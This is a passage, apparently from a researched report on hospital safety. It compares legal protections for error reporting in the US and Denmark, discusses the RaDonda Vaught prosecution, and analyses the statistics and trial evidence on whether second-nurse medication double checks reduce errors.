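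Courts have disagreed about whether ordinary incident reports qualify for legal protection, partly because hospitals use the same form for several purposes. *Court should respect privilege tied to Quality Related Event report*, from the American Medical Association (AMA), describes an Illinois case in which a doctor saw nothing abnormal on the brain scan of a patient who turned out to have had a massive stroke. The court protected most of the hospital's documents but not its report of the event, which it called "just a standard incident report". The AMA argued in a brief that the Act covers such reports. Iowa's highest court did protect a safety report, reasoning that confidentiality makes staff comfortable about raising concerns, according to the AMA's *Iowa's highest court says error-reporting document is confidential*. In July 2025 a Pennsylvania appeals court upheld the privilege for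 documents that a hospital had produced solely for its patient safety system, according to the National Law Review, though the court later withdrew that opinion and reissued it after reconsideration. A nurse filling in a form is unlikely to know whether it will be protected.

### Denmark's law against sanctions

In 2001 Danish researchers reviewed 1,097 patient records and found that 9% of hospital patients had suffered a harm event. Lundgaard and colleagues describe how the new Danish Society for Patient Safety, for which they worked, used this finding to press for a national reporting system. The government and the Copenhagen health administration paid for a study of doctors' and nurses' views, which recommended strict confidentiality and complete separation of reporting from discipline. Parliament passed the reporting law unanimously in 2003, and it took effect in January 2004.

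Reporting is compulsory in Denmark. An April 2025 order from the health ministry (Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet, 2025) gives health professionals seven days to report events that caused or could have caused serious harm or death, and any others they think could be useful for learning. The region, municipality or private hospital responsible analyses each report and forwards it, without names, to a national database.

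The ministry sets out the protection in *Forslag til Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven* (2025), a bill amending the health law. Employers may not discipline the reporter or the staff named in a report, the regulator may not act against them, and courts may not punish them, *as a result of the report*. This is the narrow kind of immunity. The regulator, Styrelsen for Patientsikkerhed, explained the limit in a 2018 letter to regions and municipalities, *Korrekt håndtering af rapporterede utilsigtede hændelser*. If a patient complains about the same mistake, staff are not protected from the consequences of the complaint. The regulator also told the regions and municipalities not to use incident reports as grounds for questioning someone's fitness to practise, which suggests it thought some might.

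| | US aviation system | US Act of 2005 | Danish law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the reporter's name | NASA, until it returns the strip | The hospital, and sometimes the patient safety organisation | The local staff who handle reports, unless the report is anonymous |
| Penalty for the mistake itself | FAA waives it on four conditions | Still possible | Still possible if evidence comes from elsewhere |
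| Use of the report against staff | FAA may not use it for enforcement | Mostly forbidden, if the document qualifies | Forbidden |
| Main gaps | Accidents and crimes | Original records and some criminal cases | Patient complaints and other outside evidence |

In 2024 the Danish government proposed abolishing the protection and the database. The Danish Society for Patient Safety called the plan completely unacceptable in *Høringssvar om UTH i sundhedsvæsenet* (2024), and pointed out that Norway had scrapped its national overview of serious events in 2019 and was bringing it back. The society also criticised the existing system as too bureaucratic. Since 2015 the agency that collected the reports had also been the regulator that disciplines health staff, and the society argued that this damaged trust despite formal barriers between the two functions.

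The government and the regions agreed in October 2024 that the regions would take over the database. Parliament then passed *Lov om ændring af sundhedsloven*, and the transfer took effect in May 2025, with the protections unchanged. Denmark had now moved the collection of reports away from the regulator, as the FAA did fifty years earlier when it handed its reports to NASA. The separation is less complete than in American aviation, because the regions run the public hospitals and employ many of the people who report. Reports should at least reach the national database without names.

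### The RaDonda Vaught case

In December 2017 a doctor at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville prescribed a sedative, Versed, for a patient who was about to have a scan. The automated medicine cabinet listed Versed under its generic name, midazolam. A nurse, RaDonda Vaught, typed the first two letters of the brand name, overrode the cabinet's restrictions and took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyses the muscles. According to the timeline in Human Factors 101's *Is human error a crime?* (2022), staff found the patient without a pulse about half an hour after the injection. They resuscitated her, but she never regained consciousness, and she died after doctors withdrew life support. When colleagues showed Vaught the drug she had given, she realised her mistake and filed a report in the hospital's own system.

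The hospital dismissed Vaught eight days later. It also settled over the death (Barber, 2022, *Why a nurse's recent homicide conviction could make America's hospitals even less safe*). The investigation began with an anonymous tip. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and abuse of an impaired adult, although both sides agreed her mistakes were unintentional. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation. Vaught now presents the case as a cautionary tale (Farmer, 2026, *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary tale*).

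It is not obvious how a just-culture policy would classify what she did. Choosing the wrong drug from a list is a slip. Using the override looks like a habit at worst, since nurses interviewed by Dekeseredy and colleagues said that overrides were part of everyday care. What is harder to excuse is that vecuronium comes as a powder that a nurse has to mix, in a vial with a warning on the cap, whereas Versed is a liquid. The district attorney's office told Reporting Texas (2022) that the jury found Vaught had made a series of decisions to ignore her training. Vaught did not deny responsibility but said that "so many things had to line up incorrectly", as Becker's Hospital Review reports in *What's changed 1 year after RaDonda Vaught's conviction?*

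The American Nurses Association condemned the verdict for "criminalizing the honest reporting of mistakes", in a statement quoted by KFF Health News. That is not quite accurate, because the jury convicted Vaught for the error, not for reporting it. Still, other nurses could see that she had reported the error promptly and was convicted anyway.

The three systems described above would have done little for her. The aviation waiver excludes accidents. The US Act could have kept a qualifying incident report out of most proceedings, but it could not have kept out the patient's chart. It also did not stop the hospital from dismissing her for the error. In Denmark, the authorities could not have acted on her report but could have acted on a complaint from the family. All three systems protect people who report near misses more than those who report a death, which is probably what staff are most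 afraid to report.

### Whether less fear means more reports

After the RaDonda Vaught verdict, the critical-care nurses' association AACN (2022) predicted that it would discourage timely and honest reporting. Linda Aiken, a professor of nursing, said in KFF Health News' *Why Nurses Are Raging and Quitting After the RaDonda Vaught Verdict* that everybody agreed. The prediction is reasonable, but no hospital or researcher seems to have published counts of reports from before and after the verdict to test it.

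The most direct evidence comes from Dekeseredy and colleagues' interviews with eight nurses at one academic hospital in the months after the verdict. All eight thought the publicity might affect how promptly nurses report errors. Some said managers had disciplined or threatened them over minor mistakes that nobody would have noticed if they had kept quiet. Nurses with strong views on the case may have been more likely to volunteer, and the interviewers did not measure what the nurses reported afterwards. The researchers also cite an older survey from Washington State, in which about half of nurses believed their employers would hold an error against them and nearly a third hesitated to report errors because of how management might react. The state's nurses' association ran the survey around 2011, shortly after a local nurse who had made a fatal dosing error took her own life, so respondents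 may have been unusually anxious.

The best-known study of the question, Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), came out of Harvard research on medication errors in hospitals in the early 1990s. It compared the error rates that trained investigators had detected in eight hospital units with the staff's ratings of their unit and its nurse manager. Edmondson expected well-run units to have fewer errors, but the units that staff rated more highly had higher detected error rates, as did those with more highly rated managers. The best units appeared to make more than ten times as many errors as the worst, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

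Edmondson then asked a second researcher, who knew neither the results nor the hypothesis, to observe the units and interview their staff. In some units, managers discussed their own mistakes openly. In others, a nurse who had made an error might be "made to feel like a two-year-old", in the words of one nurse quoted in Harvard Magazine. Edmondson concluded that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors staff make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

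This is a persuasive reading, but the study covers only eight units, and every count of errors depended partly on what staff were willing to disclose. The well-run units might also have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would have created more opportunities for error. The study is also about managers, not laws or formal just-culture programmes. Edmondson told Harvard Magazine that the effect belonged to small work groups, not to the culture of a whole organisation. If so, a national law may have limited influence, because a manager can still humiliate a nurse who is legally protected from dismissal.

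Denmark's experience supports the same conclusion. Staff filed 5,740 reports in the first year of its law, although the authorities had expected about 3,000. But the law introduced a duty to report along with the protection, so either could explain the number, and the forecast may have been too low. The reports also did not cover a large share of the harm. If 9% of patients suffer a harm event, about 64,000 admissions would produce that many harm events, and Danish hospitals admit far more patients than that in a year. Nielsen, Pedersen and Rasmussen later estimated that only 4% of incidents reached the national database.

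Other obstacles to reporting remain when fear is removed. A 2006 evaluation of the Danish law by the consultancy Ramboll found that 16% of doctors and 20% of nurses had failed to report incidents because they did not believe the system could prevent future ones. Some also thought hospitals handled the reports badly. In the US inspector general's 2012 study, staff had knowingly left about a quarter of harm events unreported. Even if fear had caused all these omissions, reporting systems would still have captured less than 40% of harm events without it. Administrators blamed some of the omissions on lack of time, and staff had not seen most of the other unreported events as reportable.

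Fear may still have played some part in that larger group. A nurse who would rather not report a bleed has a reason to think of it as a known complication. But a hospital that wants more reports should probably begin by giving staff a short list of events they must report, enough time to report them and a reply to each report, because it would need these even if nobody were afraid.

### Report counts and error rates

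Edmondson's result is a reason for caution in using the number of incident reports to measure safety. Suppose a hospital has 100 harm events in a year and staff report 14 of them. A few years later, after the hospital has improved both its care and its reporting, it has 60 harm events in a year and staff report 21 of them, or 35%. Harm has fallen by 40%, but the number of reports has risen by half.

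Someone who sees only the reports cannot tell this hospital from one where harm has stayed the same, or from one where it has become much worse:

| | Harm events | Capture rate | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 100 | 14% | 14 |
| Care improves, reporting improves a lot | 60 | 35% | 21 |
| Care stays the same, reporting improves | 100 | 21% | 21 |
| Care gets worse, reporting stays the same | 150 | 14% | 21 |

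A hospital can estimate harm from its reports if it measures the capture rate separately, for example by reviewing a random sample of charts and checking what share of the harm events in them staff had reported. It then divides the number of reports by the capture rate, so 21 reports at a capture rate of 35% give an estimate of 60 harm events. Comparing reports per thousand patients helps if one hospital is busier than another, but it leaves the capture rate unknown.

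Danish officials met the same problem in real data when the number of reported incidents fell 16%, from 51,039 in 2013 to 42,797 in 2016. Lena Graversen of the national patient safety organisation said they could not tell whether this was random variation or a real fall in incidents, according to CPH Post's *Patient safety incidents in Danish hospitals seriously under-reported* (2017). Both figures are many times higher than the 5,740 reports of 2004, but that rise is also weak evidence about safety, because staff had become used to the system and, since 2006, the rules had required them to report every type of event.

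The severity of incidents also matters. According to Graversen (2019), about 65% of the Danish incidents closed in 2018 had caused no harm and about 2% had caused serious harm. Harmless incidents can be worth studying, since a near miss may expose the same fault as a death. But a hospital that rewards staff for filing more reports may mostly get trivial ones, and one that tries to reduce the number may do so by making staff afraid to report rather than by improving care.

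There is even less evidence on whether more reporting reduces harm. Lundgaard and colleagues give some encouraging local examples. In one, Copenhagen's hospitals introduced a checking protocol after receiving 12 reports of surgery on the wrong patient or the wrong part of the body, five of them caught before the first incision. The account does not include a later count to show whether such mistakes became rarer. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010), in *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*, reviewed the literature on the Danish law and interviewed key people six years after it took effect. They found no evidence that the law had improved patient safety, despite the substantial resources spent on reporting. The law may still have improved safety, since a modest effect would be hard to detect without repeating the 2001 chart review.

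### Accountability to patients

Patients and their families may see this protection differently. If a nurse's mistake killed someone's mother, hearing that the hospital has learned from it is little comfort, especially when the hospital's analysis is privileged and the family cannot read it. In AAFS's *The Nurse Rodonda Vought Case*, a hospital investigator defended the Vaught verdict by pointing out that the jury had heard all the evidence, knew that accidents happen in hospitals and convicted her anyway. On this view, the nurses' organisations were asking for an exemption that few other people have.

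A just culture still allows punishment for recklessness, and none of the three reporting systems prevents a family from complaining or suing. Criminal law is also a poor way to hold hospitals to account. Prosecutors charged Vaught but not the hospital, whose medicine cabinet let her take out a paralysing drug by typing two letters.

Prosecutions are rare. In the British cases covered by *Towards improved understandings of medical manslaughters* (2026), prosecutors received 192 referrals over suspected medical manslaughter and charged someone in only 12. But investigations have become more common over the past 20 years, and families, among others, are now more likely to ask for them. This serves both clinicians and families poorly, because many clinicians go through a criminal investigation that ends without a charge while the families wait for a trial that does not happen.

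A *duty of candour* deals with the family's need to know. In England, healthcare providers must by law tell patients when a serious safety incident has harmed them, explain what they know and apologise. The duty followed a public inquiry by Robert Francis into failings at Stafford Hospital, and The Health Foundation compares Francis's approach with the Danish law. The two approaches are compatible, because a hospital can tell a family what happened without revealing who reported it. But the hospital must first know about the harm and be willing to disclose it. The American hospitals in the inspector general's 2025 study had told patients about only a third of the harm events.

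A hospital that takes a restorative approach goes further and asks who was hurt, what those people need and who has an obligation to provide it, rather than which rule someone broke. Staff may need help too, as the Washington nurse's death shows. The family may meet the staff involved, ask questions and hear what the hospital intends to change. This can give families an explanation and an apology that a trial might not. But it does not pay for long-term care, and families who need compensation may still have to sue. The Illinois patient whose stroke went unrecognised cannot walk and needs nursing around the clock. The documents sought in the lawsuit over her care included the incident report that the AMA wanted to keep privileged.

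## How much a second check can add

The case for a second check is that the miss rates of independent checkers multiply. Suppose a nurse who checks doses misses one error in twenty. A second nurse with the same miss rate, working independently, would miss one in twenty of the errors that got past the first, so only one in 400 would get past both. A third such nurse would reduce that to one in 8,000. In general, if two independent checkers each miss a share *m* of errors, both miss *m*². The consultant Mark Graban goes through this arithmetic in his Lean Blog essay *The Independent Double Check and the Risk of Human Error*, and objects that the checks are almost never independent.

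Medication safety organisations quote similar figures, but theirs give the share of all doses that are still wrong after one check, whereas *m*² is the share of existing errors that get past two checks. The organisations' figures come from multiplying how often one person makes a mistake by how often another person misses it. Patient Safety Solutions' *Double Check on Double Checks* (2019) cites a Canadian calculation that an independent double check cuts an error rate of 5% to 1 in 400. *Independent Double Checks*, guidance from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP) in the US, starts from an error rate of 10% and a check that catches 95% of errors, and arrives at 0.5%.

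The 95% figure is also optimistic, because it comes from studies of pharmacy work. Other second checks on ISMP's list caught 58% of errors in anaesthesia and only 15% of wrong-patient errors in one simulation.

According to Westbrook (2026), in *Outdated, overused and ineffective*, double-checking began in the United States in the 1960s, when hospitals borrowed the idea of redundancy from engineering. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, gives the example of a part with a 0.0001 chance of failing over some period. Engineers can multiply the chances for two such parts to get a 0.00000001 chance of both failing, without testing the pair in a laboratory. But in 1982 a British Airways 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean after flying into volcanic ash. The industry had thought this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault. Extra engines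 protect against faults that arise in one engine at a time, but all four were drawing in the same ash-filled air.

Felicity's case looks similar. If each of the seven checks made before anyone identified her overdose had independently missed one error in twenty, fewer than one error in a billion would have got through all seven.

### When two checkers miss the same errors

For any two checkers, the share of errors that both miss is:

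joint miss = m₁·m₂ + ρ·√(m₁(1−m₁)·m₂(1−m₂))

The first checker misses a share m₁ of errors and the second a share m₂, so they catch shares 1−m₁ and 1−m₂. The correlation between their misses is ρ (rho). It is 0 if the second checker is equally likely to miss an error whether or not the first missed it, and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. It is negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. The first part of the formula is the prediction if their misses were independent, and the second part adjusts it for the correlation.

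The formula follows from the definition of correlation. If every miss scores 1 and every catch scores 0, the covariance of the two checkers' scores is the joint miss rate minus m₁·m₂, and each checker's scores have a standard deviation of √(m(1−m)). Dividing the covariance by the product of the two standard deviations gives ρ, and rearranging gives the formula.

If both checkers have the same miss rate, the formula shortens to m² + ρ·m(1−m):

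| Each checker misses | Both miss, ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2.6% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 5.6% | 12% | 20% |
| 33.7% | 11.4% | 13.6% | 22.5% | 33.7% |

A small correlation between two checkers' misses increases the number of errors that get past both, and the proportional increase is larger when the checkers are more accurate. If each misses 5% of errors, a correlation of 0.1 nearly triples that number compared with independent checks, whereas if each misses a third, the same correlation raises it by about a fifth.

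The bottom row uses the miss rate from a 2026 simulation trial that Westbrook led. Nurses who checked alone missed 33.7% of planted errors, and pairs doing independent double checks missed 22.3%. Independence predicts 0.337² = 11.4%. The correlation that would account for the difference is:

ρ = (0.223 − 0.114) ÷ (0.337 × 0.663) ≈ 0.49

So the second nurse removed about a third of the errors that one nurse would have missed, compared with the two thirds expected if the two checks were independent.

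This calculation assumes that a pair got credit for an error if either nurse caught it. The researchers almost certainly did not require both nurses to catch it, because pairs would then normally have scored lower than single nurses, and they scored higher. But one nurse may sometimes have noticed an error and let the other talk her out of it, as happened with Felicity's first overdose. If the researchers scored that as a miss, it raises ρ even though only one of the nurses failed to notice the error.

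Reduced effort raises it too. The calculation assumes that each nurse checks as well in a pair as she does alone, but Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect the planted errors when they worked in pairs. This is *social loafing*, in which people put in less effort when they share responsibility for a task. If both nurses' detection rates fell by a tenth, each would miss 40.3% of errors and ρ would be about 0.25. If only the first nurse's rate fell, ρ would be about 0.38.

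Among the trial's less experienced nurses, pairs missed 33% of errors and single nurses missed 27%, which gives a ρ of 1.3. A correlation cannot exceed 1, so shared blind spots cannot explain this result, though chance might. The overall ρ of 0.49 is also imprecise. It could be as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9 if both miss rates were at the ends of their 95% confidence intervals.

### Errors that are hard for everyone

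Hospitals usually try to make double checks more independent by keeping the two nurses apart. This stops one from influencing the other, but they will still tend to miss the same errors if some are harder to spot than others.

Suppose there are 200 errors, half easy and half hard, and any nurse misses 5% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. On average, a nurse misses 32.5%, close to the rate in the trial. Squaring that average suggests that two nurses would both miss 10.6% of the errors, or about 21.

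The first nurse misses 5 easy errors and 60 hard ones, so the errors left for the second nurse to find are nearly all hard. She misses 36 of the 60 hard ones and probably none of the 5 easy ones. About 36 of the 200 errors, or 18.1%, therefore get past both nurses. That is equivalent to a ρ of 0.34, although neither nurse has influenced the other or made less effort.

This result comes from a software engineering paper, *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*. In it, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) studied systems in which separate programmers write versions of the same program and the computer uses the majority answer. An input's difficulty here is the share of programmers whose version would fail on it. They proved that the rate at which two randomly chosen versions both fail equals the average failure rate squared, plus the *variance* in difficulty, which measures how much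 difficulty differs between inputs. In the nurse example, each half of the errors lies 27.5 percentage points from the average, so the variance is 0.275² = 0.0756. Adding 0.325² = 0.1056 gives 0.181.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Choosing the programmers independently does not make their programs fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each have a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

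The gap can be much larger when failures are rare. In one of their examples, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, almost always on a small set of difficult ones. If failures were independent, five versions would be enough to bring the system's failure rate below one in a billion, but because the failures are concentrated on the difficult inputs, it takes seventeen.

Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could describe shared failures, because the chance of one varies with the input. The same objection applies to the ρ of 0.49 from the nurse trial, which depends on which errors the researchers planted. A ward with a different mix of errors would have a different ρ, even with the same nurses.

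How much a second check adds depends on where the error comes from. ISMP distinguishes mistakes that come from one person's thinking, such as a slip in arithmetic, from mistakes caused by the surroundings, such as picking up the wrong one of two similar packages. A second person will rarely make the same slip in arithmetic, but will see the same packages and may confuse them too. Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020), in *What are we doing when we double check?*, add that the kind of task limits how independent two people can be. Two nurses can each calculate a dose without knowing the other's answer, but a nurse who compares a label with a prescription has to read one of them first, which primes her for the other. They suggest reading the digits from right to left, which makes it harder to see the number one expects.

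A 2018 simulation on ISMP's list shows how much harder some errors are to catch than others. Single nurses caught 54% of wrong vials but only 9% of wrong doses. Pfeiffer and colleagues think this is because nurses could find a wrong vial by comparing it with the order, but had to know what the dose should have been to find a wrong one.

The pairs in that simulation did better than independence predicts, which is a problem for the argument so far. They caught all of the wrong vials, against a prediction of 79%, and 33% of the wrong doses, against 17%. Low overlap cannot explain the second result, because two nurses who each catch 9% of errors can catch at most 18% between them, even if they never catch the same one. Perhaps some pairs worked out the dose together when neither nurse would have done so alone. But the single nurses and the pairs handled different drugs, as Pfeiffer and colleagues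 point out, so the pairs may have had easier errors to find.

A hospital can also look for a second checker with different weaknesses. Suppose the first nurse still misses 5% of one half of the errors and 60% of the other half, while the second checker does the reverse. Each misses 32.5% on average, as before, but together they miss only 3% (0.05 × 0.6 in both halves), less than a third of the rate expected if their misses were independent. The second checker could be a barcode scanner. ISMP considers scanning more reliable than a second nurse for confirming the drug, dose and patient, but considers a second nurse better suited to finding a wrongly programmed pump or a mixed-up line.

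### What the checker can see

Pfeiffer and colleagues define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. Such a check can catch an error only if the error makes the two sources differ.

Lean Blog retells a nurse's anonymous account, which Graban could not verify, of an error that no comparison on the checklist would have revealed. She had to give a patient two injections: Lasix, which makes the body shed fluid, into a vein, and two units of insulin under the skin. She scanned both vials, drew up both drugs and asked a colleague to co-sign the insulin, as the hospital required. The colleague checked the patient, order, blood sugar and insulin vial label, and all were correct. But the first nurse had drawn each drug into the syringe meant for the other, so a whole vial of insulin went into the patient's vein. The nurse noticed afterwards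 that the Lasix vial was still full. The patient recovered in intensive care.

The second checker misses every error like this, so m₂ = 1. The part of the formula under the square root is then zero and the joint miss rate is m₁, the same as with the first checker alone, so the second check adds nothing, however careful or independent the colleague is.

An error in Nashville in August 2026 is much better documented. Ascension (2026), which runs the hospital, says four joint replacement patients received potassium phosphate instead of the anaesthetic mepivacaine because of a mistake in its pharmacy. WPLN, a local radio station, reports that staff gave the drug by epidural injection and that it paralysed all four patients. State investigators watched surveillance footage that, according to the local coverage Graban cites, showed a pharmacy technician filling syringes with potassium phosphate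 and labelling them as mepivacaine. Anyone who later compared a label with the order would have found that they matched.

The state regulator mainly blamed human error, according to Paone (2026) in *Tennessee Health Facilities Commission releases report on Ascension Saint Thomas Midtown*. But the pharmacy's system also let technicians override the barcode scan and enter the details by hand, which removed the one comparison that might have shown the difference.

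The joint miss rate cannot fall below the share of errors that no checker can detect. Suppose 10% of errors leave no sign in anything the checkers look at, and each checker independently misses 20% of the rest. One checker then misses 28% of all errors, two miss 13.6% and three miss 10.7%. More checkers would bring the rate closer to 10%. Someone who knew only the 28% figure and assumed independence across all errors would expect three checkers to miss about 2%.

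Lowering the floor requires changing what the checkers look at, which may make their checks less independent. An Australian nurse in the discussion that Graban read described a routine where two nurses stand together, look at the vial, say the drug and dose aloud, and watch as one of them draws it up. These nurses prime each other thoroughly, but they would probably have caught the insulin mix-up, while two nurses reading the order in separate rooms would not. The routine is slow, and she said errors still happen.

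After the Nashville error, the hospital began requiring a second pharmacist to make a final visual and physical check of spinal medicines, according to Becker's Spine Review's *Tennessee hospital tightens spinal medication protocols after error*. The second pharmacist could find a wrong drug if they had the used vials beside the syringe or could see it being filled. With only the filled and labelled syringe, they would be comparing the label with the order again. The hospital also made scan alerts stop the work until someone independently verifies the medicine. This is probably the more useful change, since the scanner reads the vial itself.

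Hospitals can also reassign an existing check to a step that lacks one. ISMP gives the example of a chemotherapy dose based on the patient's body surface area. The prescriber calculates the area, the electronic record recalculates it, and a nurse practitioner and several pharmacists confirm it, but nobody may be checking whether the drug is due on that day of the treatment cycle. One more person recalculating the area would add very little, but the same person could catch a wrong day by comparing the order with the treatment protocol.

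## What trials and ward studies of double checking found

Researchers were slow to measure how much a second nurse's check helps in practice. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a review by Koyama and four colleagues, covers studies published up to October 2018. They screened 818 articles and found only 13 studies with usable figures on double checking in hospitals. Six of the 13 recorded how often nurses did the checks but not whether the checks reduced errors, and none measured harm to patients.

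### The studies before 2019

Koyama and colleagues rated three of the 13 studies as good quality. Only one of these, by Härkänen and colleagues (2015), found a significant reduction in errors. Observers watched 32 nurses give 1,058 doses in a Finnish hospital and compared what they saw with the patients' records. The nurses double-checked 81% of the doses, and the odds ratio for an error was 0.44 (95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72). An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of an error were lower with a double check, and a confidence interval that includes 1 means chance could explain the result.

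This is the most favourable result from a real ward, but nobody assigned the checks at random. A nurse who has time to fetch a colleague probably also has time to prepare the drug carefully, so the result may overstate the benefit of the double check itself.

Two hospital trials assigned wards at random, but they had trouble counting errors. Kruse and colleagues (1992) followed 129,234 doses in an Australian geriatric unit and recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with single checks and 2.12 with double checks. They relied on staff to file incident reports for some kinds of error, and error rates fell on all the wards during the study, whichever method nurses used. Modic and colleagues (2016) studied 5,238 insulin injections. Nurses who double-checked reported their own errors anonymously, while researchers searched the other group's records for errors. This difference in counting would make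 double checking look better even if it had no effect. The difference in error rates was also no longer significant once the analysis accounted for repeated injections by the same nurse.

The good-quality study that measured only adherence, by Alsulami and colleagues (2014), covered 2,000 doses in a British children's hospital. Nurses double-checked 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time. They double-checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time, although a second person should help most with arithmetic.

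Harm would be hard to measure in any case. According to Koyama and colleagues, only about 1% to 4% of administration errors injure a patient. If nurses made an error in 10% of doses and 2% of those errors caused harm, two doses in every 1,000 would cause harm. Even if double checking halved that rate, researchers would have to follow about 23,500 doses with double checks and as many without to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. Among the studies that counted doses, only the geriatric trial was that large.

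### 5,140 doses in a Sydney children's hospital

Westbrook, a co-author of the review, and her colleagues published a much larger observational study in 2021. Over 22 weeks in 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications followed 298 nurses on nine wards of a Sydney children's hospital and recorded 5,140 doses as the nurses gave them. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's chart, without knowing how the nurses had checked it.

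Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of these doses and gave step-by-step instructions with a flow chart. The nurses did an independent double check for 36 of them (1.0%), a primed one for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the other 231 (6.5%). They nearly always brought in a second nurse but rarely kept the two checks separate.

The double checks made no detectable difference. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 double-checked doses and 71 per 100 other doses. After adjustment for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the odds ratio was 0.89 (0.65 to 1.21) for an error and 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15) for a potentially more serious one. Both error rates are far higher than the 20% to 25% of doses that Koyama and colleagues cite from earlier research. This is partly because the Sydney researchers counted any departure from the prescription,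 the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except for timing errors.

Because nearly every dose got a double check, the researchers had only 231 other doses for comparison, and nurses had partly double-checked some of those. The interval runs from a 35% reduction in the odds of an error to a 21% increase. The nurses also decided which checks to skip. Zhao and colleagues found that nurses skip checks when they are interrupted, short of time or unable to find a colleague, but also when they think the risk is low. Errors are probably more common than usual in the first three cases and less common in the last, so it is hard to say which way the nurses' choices skewed the comparison.

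The reviewer judged each dose against the chart, so the study could not have detected any benefit from double checks that caught a wrong prescription like Felicity's. It also included only 36 independent checks, too few to establish whether they work. It tested the primed double check, which the hospital's policy had produced in practice.

### When nurses chose to check

Policy required only one nurse to check the other 1,577 doses, but nurses chose to double-check 416 of them anyway. They made 29 errors per 100 double-checked doses, compared with 37 per 100 of the rest (odds ratio 0.71, 0.54 to 0.95). Most of the gap came from dose errors, which occurred at a rate of 17.3 per 100 with double-checking and 29.0 per 100 without it. Only seven of these double checks were independent, so independence cannot explain the difference.

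One possible explanation is that a nurse who asks for help has a specific question, perhaps because she is unsure of a dose, and this gives her colleague something to think about. Nurses with less than two years' experience were more likely to ask, which fits this explanation. If nurses mostly asked about doses they were unsure of, those doses would have been riskier than average, and the true benefit would be larger than it looks.

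There are also explanations less favorable to double-checking. Nurses were more likely to double-check when they were not multitasking, and people make fewer mistakes when they concentrate. The researchers adjusted for multitasking, but they could not adjust for how careful each nurse was. The drugs also differed, with creams, vitamins and inhaled medicines in the optional group and most of the complicated drugs in the mandatory group.

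The apparent difference between mandatory and voluntary checks could easily have arisen by chance. Only one of the two odds ratios is statistically significant, but their confidence intervals overlap for most of their length. The study gives hospitals a reason to test voluntary checking, but it is weak evidence that voluntary checks work better.

### Simulations with planted errors

In a simulation, researchers know exactly which errors there are to find. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder, Watson and their colleagues had 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses treat a simulated patient. They randomly assigned each pair to give either insulin, for which hospital policy required a double check, or midazolam, for which it did not. Each pair faced two errors, a wrong dose and a wrong vial.

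The double-checking pairs caught each error much more often, but the trial was small. Seven of 21 double-checking pairs caught the wrong dose, compared with two of 22 in the comparison group (odds ratio 5.0, interval 0.90 to 27.74). For the wrong vial, the odds ratio was 19.9 (interval 1.0 to 408.5). These wrong-vial figures fit counts of 11 out of 11 and 7 out of 13, so nearly half the pairs seem to be missing from that comparison.

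Koyama and colleagues classed the trial as showing no significant association, whereas Pfeiffer and colleagues treated it as evidence that double checks work. Koyama's classification seems too strict for the wrong-vial result, because an exact test gives a p-value of about 0.02 if the counts really were 11 out of 11 and 7 out of 13. The dose result is only suggestive, and two thirds of the double-checking pairs still gave the wrong dose. Observers also saw some second nurses wrongly reassure or hurry a colleague who had doubts.

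The larger trial that Westbrook led, published in March 2026, is a better test because every nurse used both methods. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. They gave some sets of medicines with single checks and others with independent double checks, in random order. Across 1,160 doses, they had 640 chances to detect a planted error.

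| Nurses | Errors detected, single check | Errors detected, independent double check | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| Five years or more | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Only the experienced nurses gained from the second check. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two groups, although the trial was small for an analysis by experience. The experienced nurses gained partly because they started from a lower level, catching fewer errors than junior nurses when working alone. The reason is unclear, but they may have relied more on habit, or the junior nurses may have followed the checking procedure more closely because they had learned it more recently.

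The researchers measured social loafing by comparing how many errors nurses caught when checking alone with how many they caught as the first checker of a pair. The job is the same in both cases, except that the first checker in a pair knows someone will check after her. Junior nurses did 26% better alone, so for them the second check apparently had to make up for errors the first checker missed because she was expecting it.

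This trial is the best evidence that an independent double check can catch errors that one nurse would miss. It had no primed double checks for comparison, so it does not show how much of the gain came from independence. It may also overstate the benefit on a ward, because the planted errors were frequent, about one for every two doses, and the nurses knew they were in an experiment. Most of the nurses said independent double checks were not feasible on a busy ward, which fits the 1% found in Sydney.

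### Ending mandatory checks in Michigan

Helen DeVos Children's Hospital in Grand Rapids, Michigan, stopped requiring double checks in its intensive care unit. Konwinski, Miller and Steenland (2021) report in *Leveraging Single-Checks to Improve Medication Safety* that the hospital had run at least four projects in five years to improve adherence, with no appreciable change in error rates. After another error in the summer of 2019, a team set out to remove the obstacles to proper double checking. The team looked for a hospital that had overcome them, found little good evidence that double checks worked, and began to question why nurses were doing them at all.

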